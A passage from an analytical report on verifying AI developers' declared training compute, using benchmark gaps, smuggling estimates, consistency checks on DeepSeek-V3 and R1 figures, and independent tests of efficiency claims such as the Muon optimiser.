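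Zhang and colleagues have far more data. Because scores varied so much among models with similar pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models at a given compute do not exceed, rather than a typical score. At 10^24 FLOP, this limit is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. A verifier could flag models that exceed the limit, but 2% will do so by construction, even if every compute figure is correct. Among 7,000 model versions, that is 140 on each benchmark.

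Two of their other findings help a verifier choose what to measure. Before post-training, a larger model quite often scores below a smaller one, but the best scores after post-training rise much more steadily with compute. They also found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation across benchmarks, and that only the first clearly rose with compute. A verifier should therefore measure the gap on something like that first, general factor, because a model that is outstanding at one kind of task may just come from a developer with unusual priorities. On Ho and colleagues' scale, for example, Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

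### Where a prior could come from

No international agreement on training compute is in force, so there is no record of how often members cheat. Under a working agreement, random audits would be the best way to estimate that rate. If inspectors checked 60 randomly chosen declarations and found 3 false, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. With priors across that interval, the posterior probability of cheating for the 10x gain at 3x a year runs from 2% to 26%. The audits would have to be thorough, since a declaration would count as honest if inspectors missed the hidden run.

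Until then, the nearest evidence is about smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their likely sales, which gave a median of about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

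Trade records point the same way. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it isn't proof, because two customs services can classify the same shipment differently.

Other estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit networks, compiled cases from six months of government records and warned that they almost certainly understate the true volume. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* covers a November 2026 investigation by The Information,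 which alleged that one network had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips to China. Reuters could not verify the allegation.

The smuggling figures mainly show that hidden runs are feasible. Suppose a developer declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP but uses five times that. The missing 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 3,100 H100s for three months at half their peak speed, or half a percent of Epoch AI's median estimate, so a verifier can't dismiss the suspicion by arguing that the chips don't exist. But even if a third of a country's chips are contraband, it doesn't follow that a third of its developers misreport their training, because a developer could truthfully declare smuggled chips to a treaty body. The verifier might reasonably double the prior to 10% for a developer with access to this market, which would raise the posterior for the 10x gain from 10% to 19%. It has no reason to change the prior on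 the basis of these figures for a developer that can buy all the chips it wants.

### Looking only at the outliers

Verifiers, journalists and rival governments will investigate the models that surprise them rather than every model. In a large enough group of models, some will beat expectations even if every developer reported its compute honestly.

With normal progress at 3x a year and a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude, a model with honestly reported compute has a 0.6% chance of showing a gain of 30x or more. Among a hundred such models, though, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a gain that large, and the largest gain will typically be about 29x.

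If the verifier gives every model the same prior, the posterior of 47% already allows for this. It is the same whether the model was picked at random or was the most surprising of a hundred. If the verifier raises the prior because the model looks suspicious and then applies the likelihood ratio, it mistakenly counts the same surprise twice. Only separate evidence, such as an unexplained purchase of chips, justifies a higher prior.

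Suppose 5 out of 100 models used five times their declared compute. If the verifier investigates every model with an apparent gain of at least 10x, it will open about twelve cases, three of them justified. With a threshold of 30x, it will open one or two cases, about two-thirds of them justified, but on average it will miss four of the five offenders.

Even these figures assume a normal distribution in the tails, where that assumption is least reliable. Occasional breakthroughs probably make very large honest gains more common than a normal distribution allows, and in that case 47% is too high. Ho and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress as a whole. When they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period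 covered. They recommend using it with other evidence to flag cases that deserve further investigation. A verifier would need to test an alarm for single models in the same way before relying on it.

Retesting the outlier on new questions is an easy precaution. Part of any extreme score is luck, so the model will usually score lower the second time.

### Innocent causes of a large gap

OpenAI's o1 shows how badly the calculation can go wrong. In an article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI reported that o1, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on MATH Level 5, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o using additional training that took less than 10% of the original pre-training compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale the two models are 0.51 units apart, which converts to an apparent gain of about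 20x. A verifier that allowed for a full year of normal progress at 3x would have put the probability of hidden compute at around 30%. If it had used GPQA Diamond alone, at 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, it would have calculated a gain of well over 200x.

Some of that improvement came from letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a "non-model gain", an improvement that doesn't come from a better base model. They group these gains by source, which can be more computation at answer time, the tools and software around the model, or restricted assets such as classified data. They worry that safety tests before release will miss abilities that users add later. A verifier may mistakenly attribute those abilities to training.

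The effects can be large. Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's much larger o3-mini after researchers had it generate and combine many attempts at each problem. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. And they cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. A state that demonstrated its model with such data could look like a flagrant violator even if it had trained nothing in secret.

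To remedy this, a verifier can test the old and new models without tools and with the same token budget, but it has to choose that budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured scores over a range of budgets and found that newer models scored higher at the largest budget on most benchmarks. On every benchmark, newer models also tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets, but how much they gained from additional tokens after that varied by benchmark. The gap between two models can therefore be wide at one budget and narrow at another, so the verifier should measure it at several. It can't safely reuse developers' published scores for older models, because those may come from quite different budgets.

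Training aimed at a benchmark inflates the gap most where small models can do well. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at the start and end of the period their data covers. That score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Larger models kept their advantage on MMLU-Pro. A surprisingly high score on MMLU-Pro is harder to get without a lot of compute, so it should worry a verifier more than an equally surprising score in mathematics.

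Leaked test questions have a similar effect, and Zhang and colleagues show one way to look for them. Models released after the AIME 2025 competition could have been trained on its questions. If so, they should do better on AIME 2025 than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. The 90 models studied showed a small shift in that direction. Chance alone would produce one that large about 15% of the time, but modest leakage remains possible. A verifier could check a single suspect model in the same way, by writing a new test and seeing whether the model's lead over older models shrinks.

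Distillation and synthetic data affect the compute side of the comparison. Epoch AI's article reports that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and that the text came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Developers also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during post-training, and current rules mostly don't count that compute. Epoch AI's estimates leave out synthetic data and similar uses. If a verifier takes its reference models from Epoch AI's database and the new developer's declaration includes these uses, the apparent gain will be too small and could conceal an understatement of compute. If older developers declared all their compute and the new one declares only its final training run, the gain will be too large.

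Total compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI notes that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so a single total was a fair guide then. Compute for reasoning training has since grown about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and it has improved models far more per operation. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. Two honest developers with the same total can now produce models of very different capability if they divide it differently between pre-training and reasoning training. Because capability now varies more at the same total, beating expectations by a given margin is weaker evidence of hidden compute.

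A verifier can include the innocent causes in the formula. Suppose that one honest model in five has a boost from one of them that looks like five times the compute. The new likelihood ratio is the old one, L, divided by (0.8 + 0.2 × L). For the 30x gain at 3x a year, L is 17 and the new ratio is about 4, so the posterior drops from 47% to 18%. The new ratio can't exceed 5, however large the gap, so with a prior of 5% the posterior can't exceed 21%. To raise it further, the verifier has to rule out the innocent causes one by one or find evidence other than test scores.

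## Do the developer's declared figures agree with each other?

A developer that declares its training compute usually publishes other figures about the run, such as the model's size, the amount of training text and the number of chips. A verifier can calculate the compute once from the model's size and the amount of text, and again from the number of chips and the training time, then compare the results. A mismatch shows that the declaration is careless or incomplete, but a match is limited evidence that it is accurate, because the developer supplied all the figures and could have chosen them to fit.

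### Two estimates of the same run

The parameter-based estimate starts from the model. To make a prediction, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. So

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text, but the omission is small in ordinary pre-training. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

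The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Chips cannot sustain their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation, the fraction of peak speed achieved, at 20% to 60% for language models. Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so a verifier that assumes the wrong one of these formats will misestimate the compute by a factor of two. When a developer mixes formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format, which may overestimate the compute.

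They prefer the hardware-based estimate for regulation because it works for any training method and because developers tend to guard their architecture and data more closely than their chip use. If a model's weights are published, though, anyone can inspect its architecture, while only the developer has the chip records.

### How close the estimates should be

Erben and colleagues propose that a regulator ask for both estimates and treat a gap of more than 10x as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates of the same run can differ by up to 2x, because somebody usually has to guess one of the inputs. If the gap is between 2x and 10x, the regulator should ask the developer for the inputs and the reasons behind them.

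This concordance check gets harder to fool as the regulator adds estimates from other sources, such as energy use. But Erben and colleagues accept that it can't detect fraudulent reporting, since the regulator only compares the developer's numbers with one another. They think comparing developers would help somewhat.

### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives nearly everything a verifier needs for both estimates. The model has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

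6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives

180,000 × 14.8 = 2.664 million hours

DeepSeek's own table has exactly the same total for pre-training. DeepSeek probably calculated it by the same multiplication, using a rounded rate, instead of adding up its logs. If so, the hours agree with the tokens only because they were calculated from them, and the verifier learns nothing from the agreement.

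DeepSeek did not give the remaining two inputs, peak speed and utilisation. Epoch AI assumed the chips were the PCIe version of the H800, which does 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. The 2.664 million hours are 9.6 billion seconds, so at full utilisation the chips could have done at most about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 4.4 times the parameter-based estimate, which means the chips ran at about 23% of their peak.

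A utilisation of 23% is near the bottom of the usual range. If the chips could do 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure Erben and colleagues give for the H100, utilisation falls to 17%, a little below the range. The true figure is probably somewhat higher than both, because DeepSeek kept attention and a few other operations in slower, more precise formats, which lowered the peak the chips could reach.

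Epoch AI asked why the run took so much chip time when it needed so little arithmetic, and attributes this to communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts across many chips, so in each of 58 layers, each token's data had to travel to the eight experts that would process it. In the forward pass alone, sending the data to the experts comes to about 10^20 bytes over the whole run, which would take more than 11 days over the slower of the cluster's two kinds of connection. Adding the return journeys and the backward pass could take the total past the 55 days that the run lasted. To limit the delay, DeepSeek did the communication and the arithmetic at the same time. It also sent each token to at most four machines, so that more of the traffic went over the fast connections inside each machine. If this explanation is right, low utilisation is about what one would expect.

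Comparing DeepSeek with Meta avoids guessing the chips' peak speed or utilisation. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article by a researcher who trains open models at the institute Ai2, Meta used 30.8 million GPU hours on Llama 3 405B. That is over eleven times as many as DeepSeek used, but it doesn't show that Meta was wasteful, because the Llama run also needed over eleven times as much arithmetic, with all 405 billion parameters active. Both developers got about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP out of each GPU hour. The match is partly luck, because DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic should have made its run faster, while communication between chips slowed it down. Still, a verifier who applied Meta's rate to the arithmetic in DeepSeek's run would have predicted DeepSeek's GPU hours almost exactly.

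*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result with its own formulas, which give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all stages of training. It also applies the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the declared 14.8 trillion. The token agreement deserves less weight because the calculation uses all 671 billion parameters. With only the 37 billion active ones, the same rule gives 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the declared number.

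### R1 and the later figures

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, gave no compute figure, so Epoch AI worked one out from the procedure for R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1:

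compute ≈ steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

The factor of 8 is the sum of 4 for generating each token and 4 for the backward pass. The figure for generation is double the usual one because V3's attention needs a lot of arithmetic. Epoch AI inferred about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer from the charts in the paper. It had no data on the number of questions and answers per step, so it used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, from DeepSeek's earlier work. This gave an estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, costing around $1 million. Epoch AI called the borrowed batch size its biggest source of uncertainty and said the estimate could easily be double the true figure.

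Epoch AI assumed a batch size of 65,536 answers per step, which was 128 times too large. A later version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each, or 512 answers. Training took 10,400 steps, more than Epoch AI thought, but with DeepSeek's numbers Epoch AI's formula gives only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

The later version also contains a cost table. Training R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Training R1 itself took another 41,000, and creating example answers took 5,000. DeepSeek priced the total of 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each, or $294,000. That total leaves out the training of V3, which R1 started from, and preliminary experiments on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

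At the chip speed Epoch AI assumed, 101,000 chip-hours at full utilisation come to 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, so it must be wrong if the declared hours are correct. Other estimates put R1's reasoning training at about a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. These are probably too high, because R1-Zero took only about 4% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training.

DeepSeek's corrected figures don't agree with each other very well either. If the chips had run at 23% utilisation, as in pre-training, 101,000 chip-hours would have produced about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 20 times what the formula gives, well over Erben and colleagues' 10x threshold. If the answers were longer, averaging 8,000 tokens (roughly the length Epoch AI thought they had reached by the end of training), the formula gives about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and the gap shrinks to about tenfold.

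An innocent explanation is that the chips spent most of the time waiting. A model generates an answer one token after another, so a batch can't finish before its longest answer does. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192, which makes 650 batches over the run, and capped each answer at 32,768 tokens for most of training and 65,536 near the end. Epoch AI says DeepSeek served R1 to users at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, if the longest answer in every batch reached the cap, generation would have taken about 143 of the 198 hours, however many chips DeepSeek used. That would make utilisation of 1% to 2% believable. The usual range of 20% to 60% comes from pre-training, and a verifier who applied it to reinforcement learning could accuse an honest developer.

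### The argument over cost in 2025

DeepSeek's table for V3 lists 2.664 million GPU hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At $2 an hour, the total is $5.576 million. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people repeated this figure as the cost of developing the model, and others concluded that DeepSeek was lying. One reason for doubt was that Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much compute and was clearly worse. Epoch AI attributed the difference to algorithmic progress, because the Llama model lacked many of V3's design improvements.

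*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is the best-known rebuttal of the figure. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the less powerful H20. These included about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. They put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the servers' operating costs at $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

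Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure "wrong", but they objected to how people used it. They compared this to presenting one item from a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Interconnects made a similar criticism, then added a note that DeepSeek had been open about what it excluded.

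The $5.576 million and $1.6 billion figures can both be true, because the first is the price of renting 2.788 million chip-hours and the second is the price of equipment that lasts for years. At Interconnects' market price of $30,000 for an H100, even the declared cluster of 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million to buy, 11 times the declared cost of the run. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s for a year, training V3 would have used about 3% of their time.

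The size of the fleet still matters to a verifier because it limits how large an undeclared run could have been. With only 2,048 chips, DeepSeek could not have done much more computation in 55 days than it declared unless it ran them more efficiently. Ten thousand H800s running at the same rate for the same time would have produced about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the declared run. Like the smuggling figures, this shows only that a larger run was possible.

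Fleet estimates were also vague, and people sometimes mixed up the units. Interconnects cites a range of 20,000 to 50,000 A100-equivalents and attributes the upper figure to Dylan Patel. But Patel's 50,000 were Hopper chips, a mix of models with very different speeds, so the two counts aren't interchangeable. Patel and colleagues present their numbers as beliefs and refer readers to their Accelerator Model for details.

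Epoch AI found the accusation that DeepSeek had under-reported its figures implausible and saw no evidence for it. DeepSeek's reported cluster and costs were about what one would expect for a model of V3's design, and if anything a little high. Epoch AI's conclusion is sound as far as whether the figures agree, but some false figures would also have passed the same check.

Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had deliberately left the compute out of its first R1 paper, because the number would have shown that it had more chips than people believed. The figures DeepSeek later published, 512 chips for under 12 days, don't support this, but they are also self-reported and leave out the experiments.

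### What the published files confirm

Outsiders can confirm the model's size and design. DeepSeek published V3's weights along with a configuration file that lists the model's dimensions, and Epoch AI used the file to count the parameters. There are 58 layers with experts, 256 experts in each layer for the routing component to choose from, and three tables of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers in each expert:

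58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters

The experts hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The model uses the other 17 billion for every token. It also uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, which adds a thirty-second of the 654 billion, or about 20 billion. The total matches the declared 37 billion active parameters. If DeepSeek had given false parameter counts, somebody would almost certainly have noticed within days.

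Readers have to take the other inputs on trust. The published files don't include the number of training tokens, and the number of chips and the hours are in DeepSeek's logs. (Weights can contain traces of the type of chip that produced them, but that is a different kind of evidence.) DeepSeek also reports that training was stable and that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Outsiders can't check this, because the released model could look exactly the same if DeepSeek had abandoned a run halfway and started again.

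The files don't show what experiments DeepSeek ran either. Before training V3 with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens, a test that the cost table leaves out. The Interconnects article says its author's team tuned about 1,000 models to settle on the post-training recipe for Tülu 3. It guesses that DeepSeek's pre-training experiments for V3 used two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported. That would be 7 to 13 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to matter under a rule that counted experiments.

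The compute used to generate training data is just as hard to see. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from one of its R1-series models during post-training, but the cost table has no separate line for running that model. DeepSeek also reports that it pre-trained V3 only on web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders have only DeepSeek's word that it didn't generate such text on purpose.

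### How a false token count could fit

Outsiders can confirm the active parameters, so a developer that wants to declare less compute than it used has to understate the tokens. It can declare the true hours, because outsiders don't know its utilisation. Suppose a developer trained a model like V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens in 2.664 million hours but declared 14.8 trillion tokens. The true utilisation would be 46% and the declared figures would imply 23%, both within the usual range. Even a true count of 39 trillion tokens would require only 60% utilisation. Epoch AI's communication estimate makes 60% unlikely for a design like V3's, but the verifier doesn't know how efficient the developer's engineers are.

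The 10x threshold would let a much bigger lie pass. If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, the middle of the usual range, the hours imply 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the declaration would pass with as few as 2.6 trillion tokens. For pre-training, a verifier should question the declaration once the gap reaches about 3x.

A developer that understates only its token count also declares a training speed that is too low, and an outsider with the same chips could test that speed. At the declared rate, 2,048 H800s process ten billion tokens of V3 training in under an hour. If a skilled team ran the published design on that many H800s and processed tokens twice as fast, the declaration would be in doubt. A slower result would prove little, since the developer's engineers might just be better.

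A developer is harder to catch if it understates its tokens and chips by the same factor. The table shows an invented developer that uses V3's design and trains for 54 days, but reports only a quarter of its actual tokens and chips.

| | True | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 59.2 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| H800 chips | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Chip-hours | 10.7 million | 2.7 million |
| Chip-hours per trillion tokens | 180,000 | 180,000 |
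| Utilisation | 23% | 23% |
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The declared figures are identical to DeepSeek's and pass every comparison above, but the true run is over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The figures would also pass the timing test, because the declared speed is true. An expert might wonder how the developer got such a good model from so little text, but that is the same surprise the verifier started with. To catch this developer, a verifier would need evidence of the other 6,144 chips or the other 44 trillion tokens from a source the developer doesn't control.

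## Can outsiders reproduce the gain from the published method?

A developer can make all its figures agree by understating its tokens and chips by the same factor, but it has much less control over what happens when other people try its method. If it publishes an open recipe, meaning a training method complete enough to repeat, outsiders can check whether the method gets as much capability out of each FLOP as its declared figures imply.

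### Splitting a gain into techniques

Repeating the whole training run would be the most direct check, but a verifier can start with something cheaper. It lists the techniques in the recipe and measures each one by ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component and keeps the rest the same. If the model without the technique needs 1.4 times as much compute to do equally well, the technique is worth 1.4x. The verifier then compares the product of these gains with the apparent efficiency gain:

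apparent efficiency gain = gain from technique 1 × gain from technique 2 × … × remainder

Suppose a new model shows an apparent gain of 10x. Ablations attribute 2x to sparse experts, 1.4x to a new training algorithm and 1.3x to several smaller changes combined. Multiplied together, these account for 3.6x, leaving a factor of about 2.7x unexplained. Hidden compute could explain the remainder, but so could better data, training aimed at the benchmark, or a technique the developer didn't publish.

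Small errors in the ablations have large effects on the remainder. Researchers usually compare two versions of a model by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and loss falls very slowly as compute grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A 2% change in loss then corresponds to about a 40% change in compute (2% ÷ 0.05). If the comparison model is trained with slightly bad settings, the technique under test will look far more valuable than it is.

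### What DeepSeek's techniques save

A technique can save arithmetic, chip time or memory, but only saving arithmetic explains a gain measured in FLOP. DeepSeek's best-known techniques differ a lot in which of these they save.

Sparse experts save arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about an eighteenth of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The gain is much smaller than 18x, though, because an ordinary model of the same size would probably be more capable. The fair comparison is with an ordinary model that performs equally well, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of about 2x over such a model.

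Multi-head latent attention (MLA) mainly saves memory. When a model generates text, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. As Mohanty (2025) explains in *The DeepSeek Series*, MLA stores one compressed set for each token and reconstructs the keys and values when needed. The reconstruction takes extra arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, attention in V3 needs as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, while in Llama 3 70B that happens at about 50,000. MLA can therefore increase the FLOP count of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates long answers.

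FP8 arithmetic, which uses 8-bit numbers, saves chip time and halves the memory the numbers take up. The FLOP total stays the same, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers still counts as one operation. The danger is that 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values. According to Mohanty, DeepSeek guarded against this by scaling small blocks of numbers separately and regularly switching to 32 bits when adding up results.

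| Technique | Training FLOP | Chip time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | Lower | Lower, but communication between chips uses up part of the saving | Higher than for an ordinary model with as many active parameters |
| Multi-head latent attention | Little change in pre-training, higher when generating answers | Depends on whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck | Lower |
| FP8 arithmetic | No change | Lower | Lower |
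| Communicating and calculating at the same time | No change | Lower | Little change |

FP8 helps explain why V3 was cheap to train, but not why it did better than Llama 3 70B with about half the FLOP. To explain that, the verifier has to examine the experts, the attention design, the data and the smaller choices in the recipe. DeepSeek's reports describe many of these smaller choices. For example, DeepSeek-V2 used extra penalties during training to spread tokens evenly among the experts. V3 instead gave each expert an adjustable bias that falls when the expert is overloaded, and it sent each token to eight experts rather than six.

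MLA might also contribute to the gain by making the model better for the same compute. DeepSeek reported in its V2 paper that MLA performed significantly better than grouped-query and multi-query attention, two common ways of shrinking the stored keys and values. Epoch AI thinks this may have contributed to the model's quality but is unsure how far to trust the results. DeepSeek ran both sides of the comparison and had an interest in the outcome. MLA's advantage over grouped-query attention would help explain an apparent gain only if the older models in the verifier's comparison used grouped-query attention.

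### Muon, from claim to independent test

Outsiders have tested one efficiency claim unusually thoroughly. It concerns the optimiser, the algorithm that decides how to adjust the weights after each batch of text. The usual choice, AdamW, works out a separate adjustment for every weight. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as one matrix. It starts from M, a running average of recent adjustments, which can be written as

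M = U Σ Vᵀ

where Σ gives the strength of the adjustment in each direction. Muon drops Σ and applies U Vᵀ, so that all directions get the same strength and a few dominant ones can't monopolise the learning. In practice it approximates U Vᵀ with about five rounds of matrix multiplication.

The early results came from tiny models. On a public benchmark with a small fixed model and dataset, a tuned version of Muon reaches the target loss in 3,325 steps, 41% fewer than the 5,625 AdamW takes.

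In February 2025, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, claimed in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that the gain carried over to larger models. At first their gain shrank as they trained larger models on more text, because some weights kept growing. They fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and by rescaling Muon's adjustments to about the size of AdamW's. They then used each optimiser to train models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed about 52% of the FLOP that AdamW needed to reach the same loss.

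Their own fitted curves suggest that the saving shrinks with scale. They are

loss with Muon = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

loss with AdamW = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

where C is compute. AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as C grows. The largest test model took about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, and V3 took roughly ten thousand times more. If the ratio is 52% at the first size, the curves imply about 74% at the second, so the gain falls from 1.9x to 1.35x. The exponents have only three decimal places, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

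Liu and colleagues also trained a larger model, Moonlight, with 15.29 billion parameters, of which 2.24 billion are active. They trained one version with Muon and another with AdamW and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens. They also reported scores for a small DeepSeek model with almost the same design, which DeepSeek had trained with AdamW on 1.33 trillion tokens.

| Test | DeepSeek's model, AdamW | Moonshot's model, AdamW | Moonshot's model, Muon |
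|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31.4 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.7 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 29.3 | 37.2 |

The middle column shows that most of the improvement on MMLU and GSM8K, and over half of it on MATH, came from something other than Muon. Better data is the most likely cause, since the designs differ only slightly and DeepSeek's model was trained on more text. Muon accounts for most of the improvement only in programming, though somebody who saw only the first and last columns would probably have credited it with the whole difference. The finished Moonlight scored 45.3% on MATH, against 17.1% for a similar DeepSeek model trained on the same number of tokens, but Moonshot had saved its best mathematics, code and reasoning text for the last 500 billion tokens.

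The independent tests found smaller gains. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimisers on public text. They tuned each one by changing one setting at a time and keeping changes that lowered the loss, until no further change helped. Correcting a single setting in a recipe widely used as the AdamW baseline made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, so many of the 2x gains in the literature may come from poorly tuned baselines. Against a well-tuned AdamW, Muon's speedup was at most 1.4x, and it shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon no longer improved average benchmark scores (66.98 against 67.15 for AdamW), and they predicted from fitted curves that it would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

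Wen and colleagues also objected to comparing models partway through training, as Moonshot had done at 1.2 trillion tokens. Developers make smaller adjustments to a model's weights toward the end of a run, which can reverse the ranking of two optimisers.

Qiu and colleagues suspected that much of the disagreement came from the settings used for larger models, which are too expensive to tune directly. They derived rules for adjusting these settings to a model's size. With the rules, Muon's gain stayed at about 1.4x as models grew, but with unadjusted settings it quickly disappeared. They consider Moonshot's own rule for rescaling Muon incorrect. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, instead blamed the usual form of weight decay. They replaced it with a method that holds the size of each weight matrix constant, and recovered part of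 the lost gain.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Moonshot) | 0.4–1.5 billion | 1.9x |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.13 billion | 1.4x |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2 billion | 1.1x |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19–1.4 billion | 1.4x |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026, standard Muon | 1.2 billion | 1.1x |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026, modified Muon | 1.2 billion | 1.2–1.3x |

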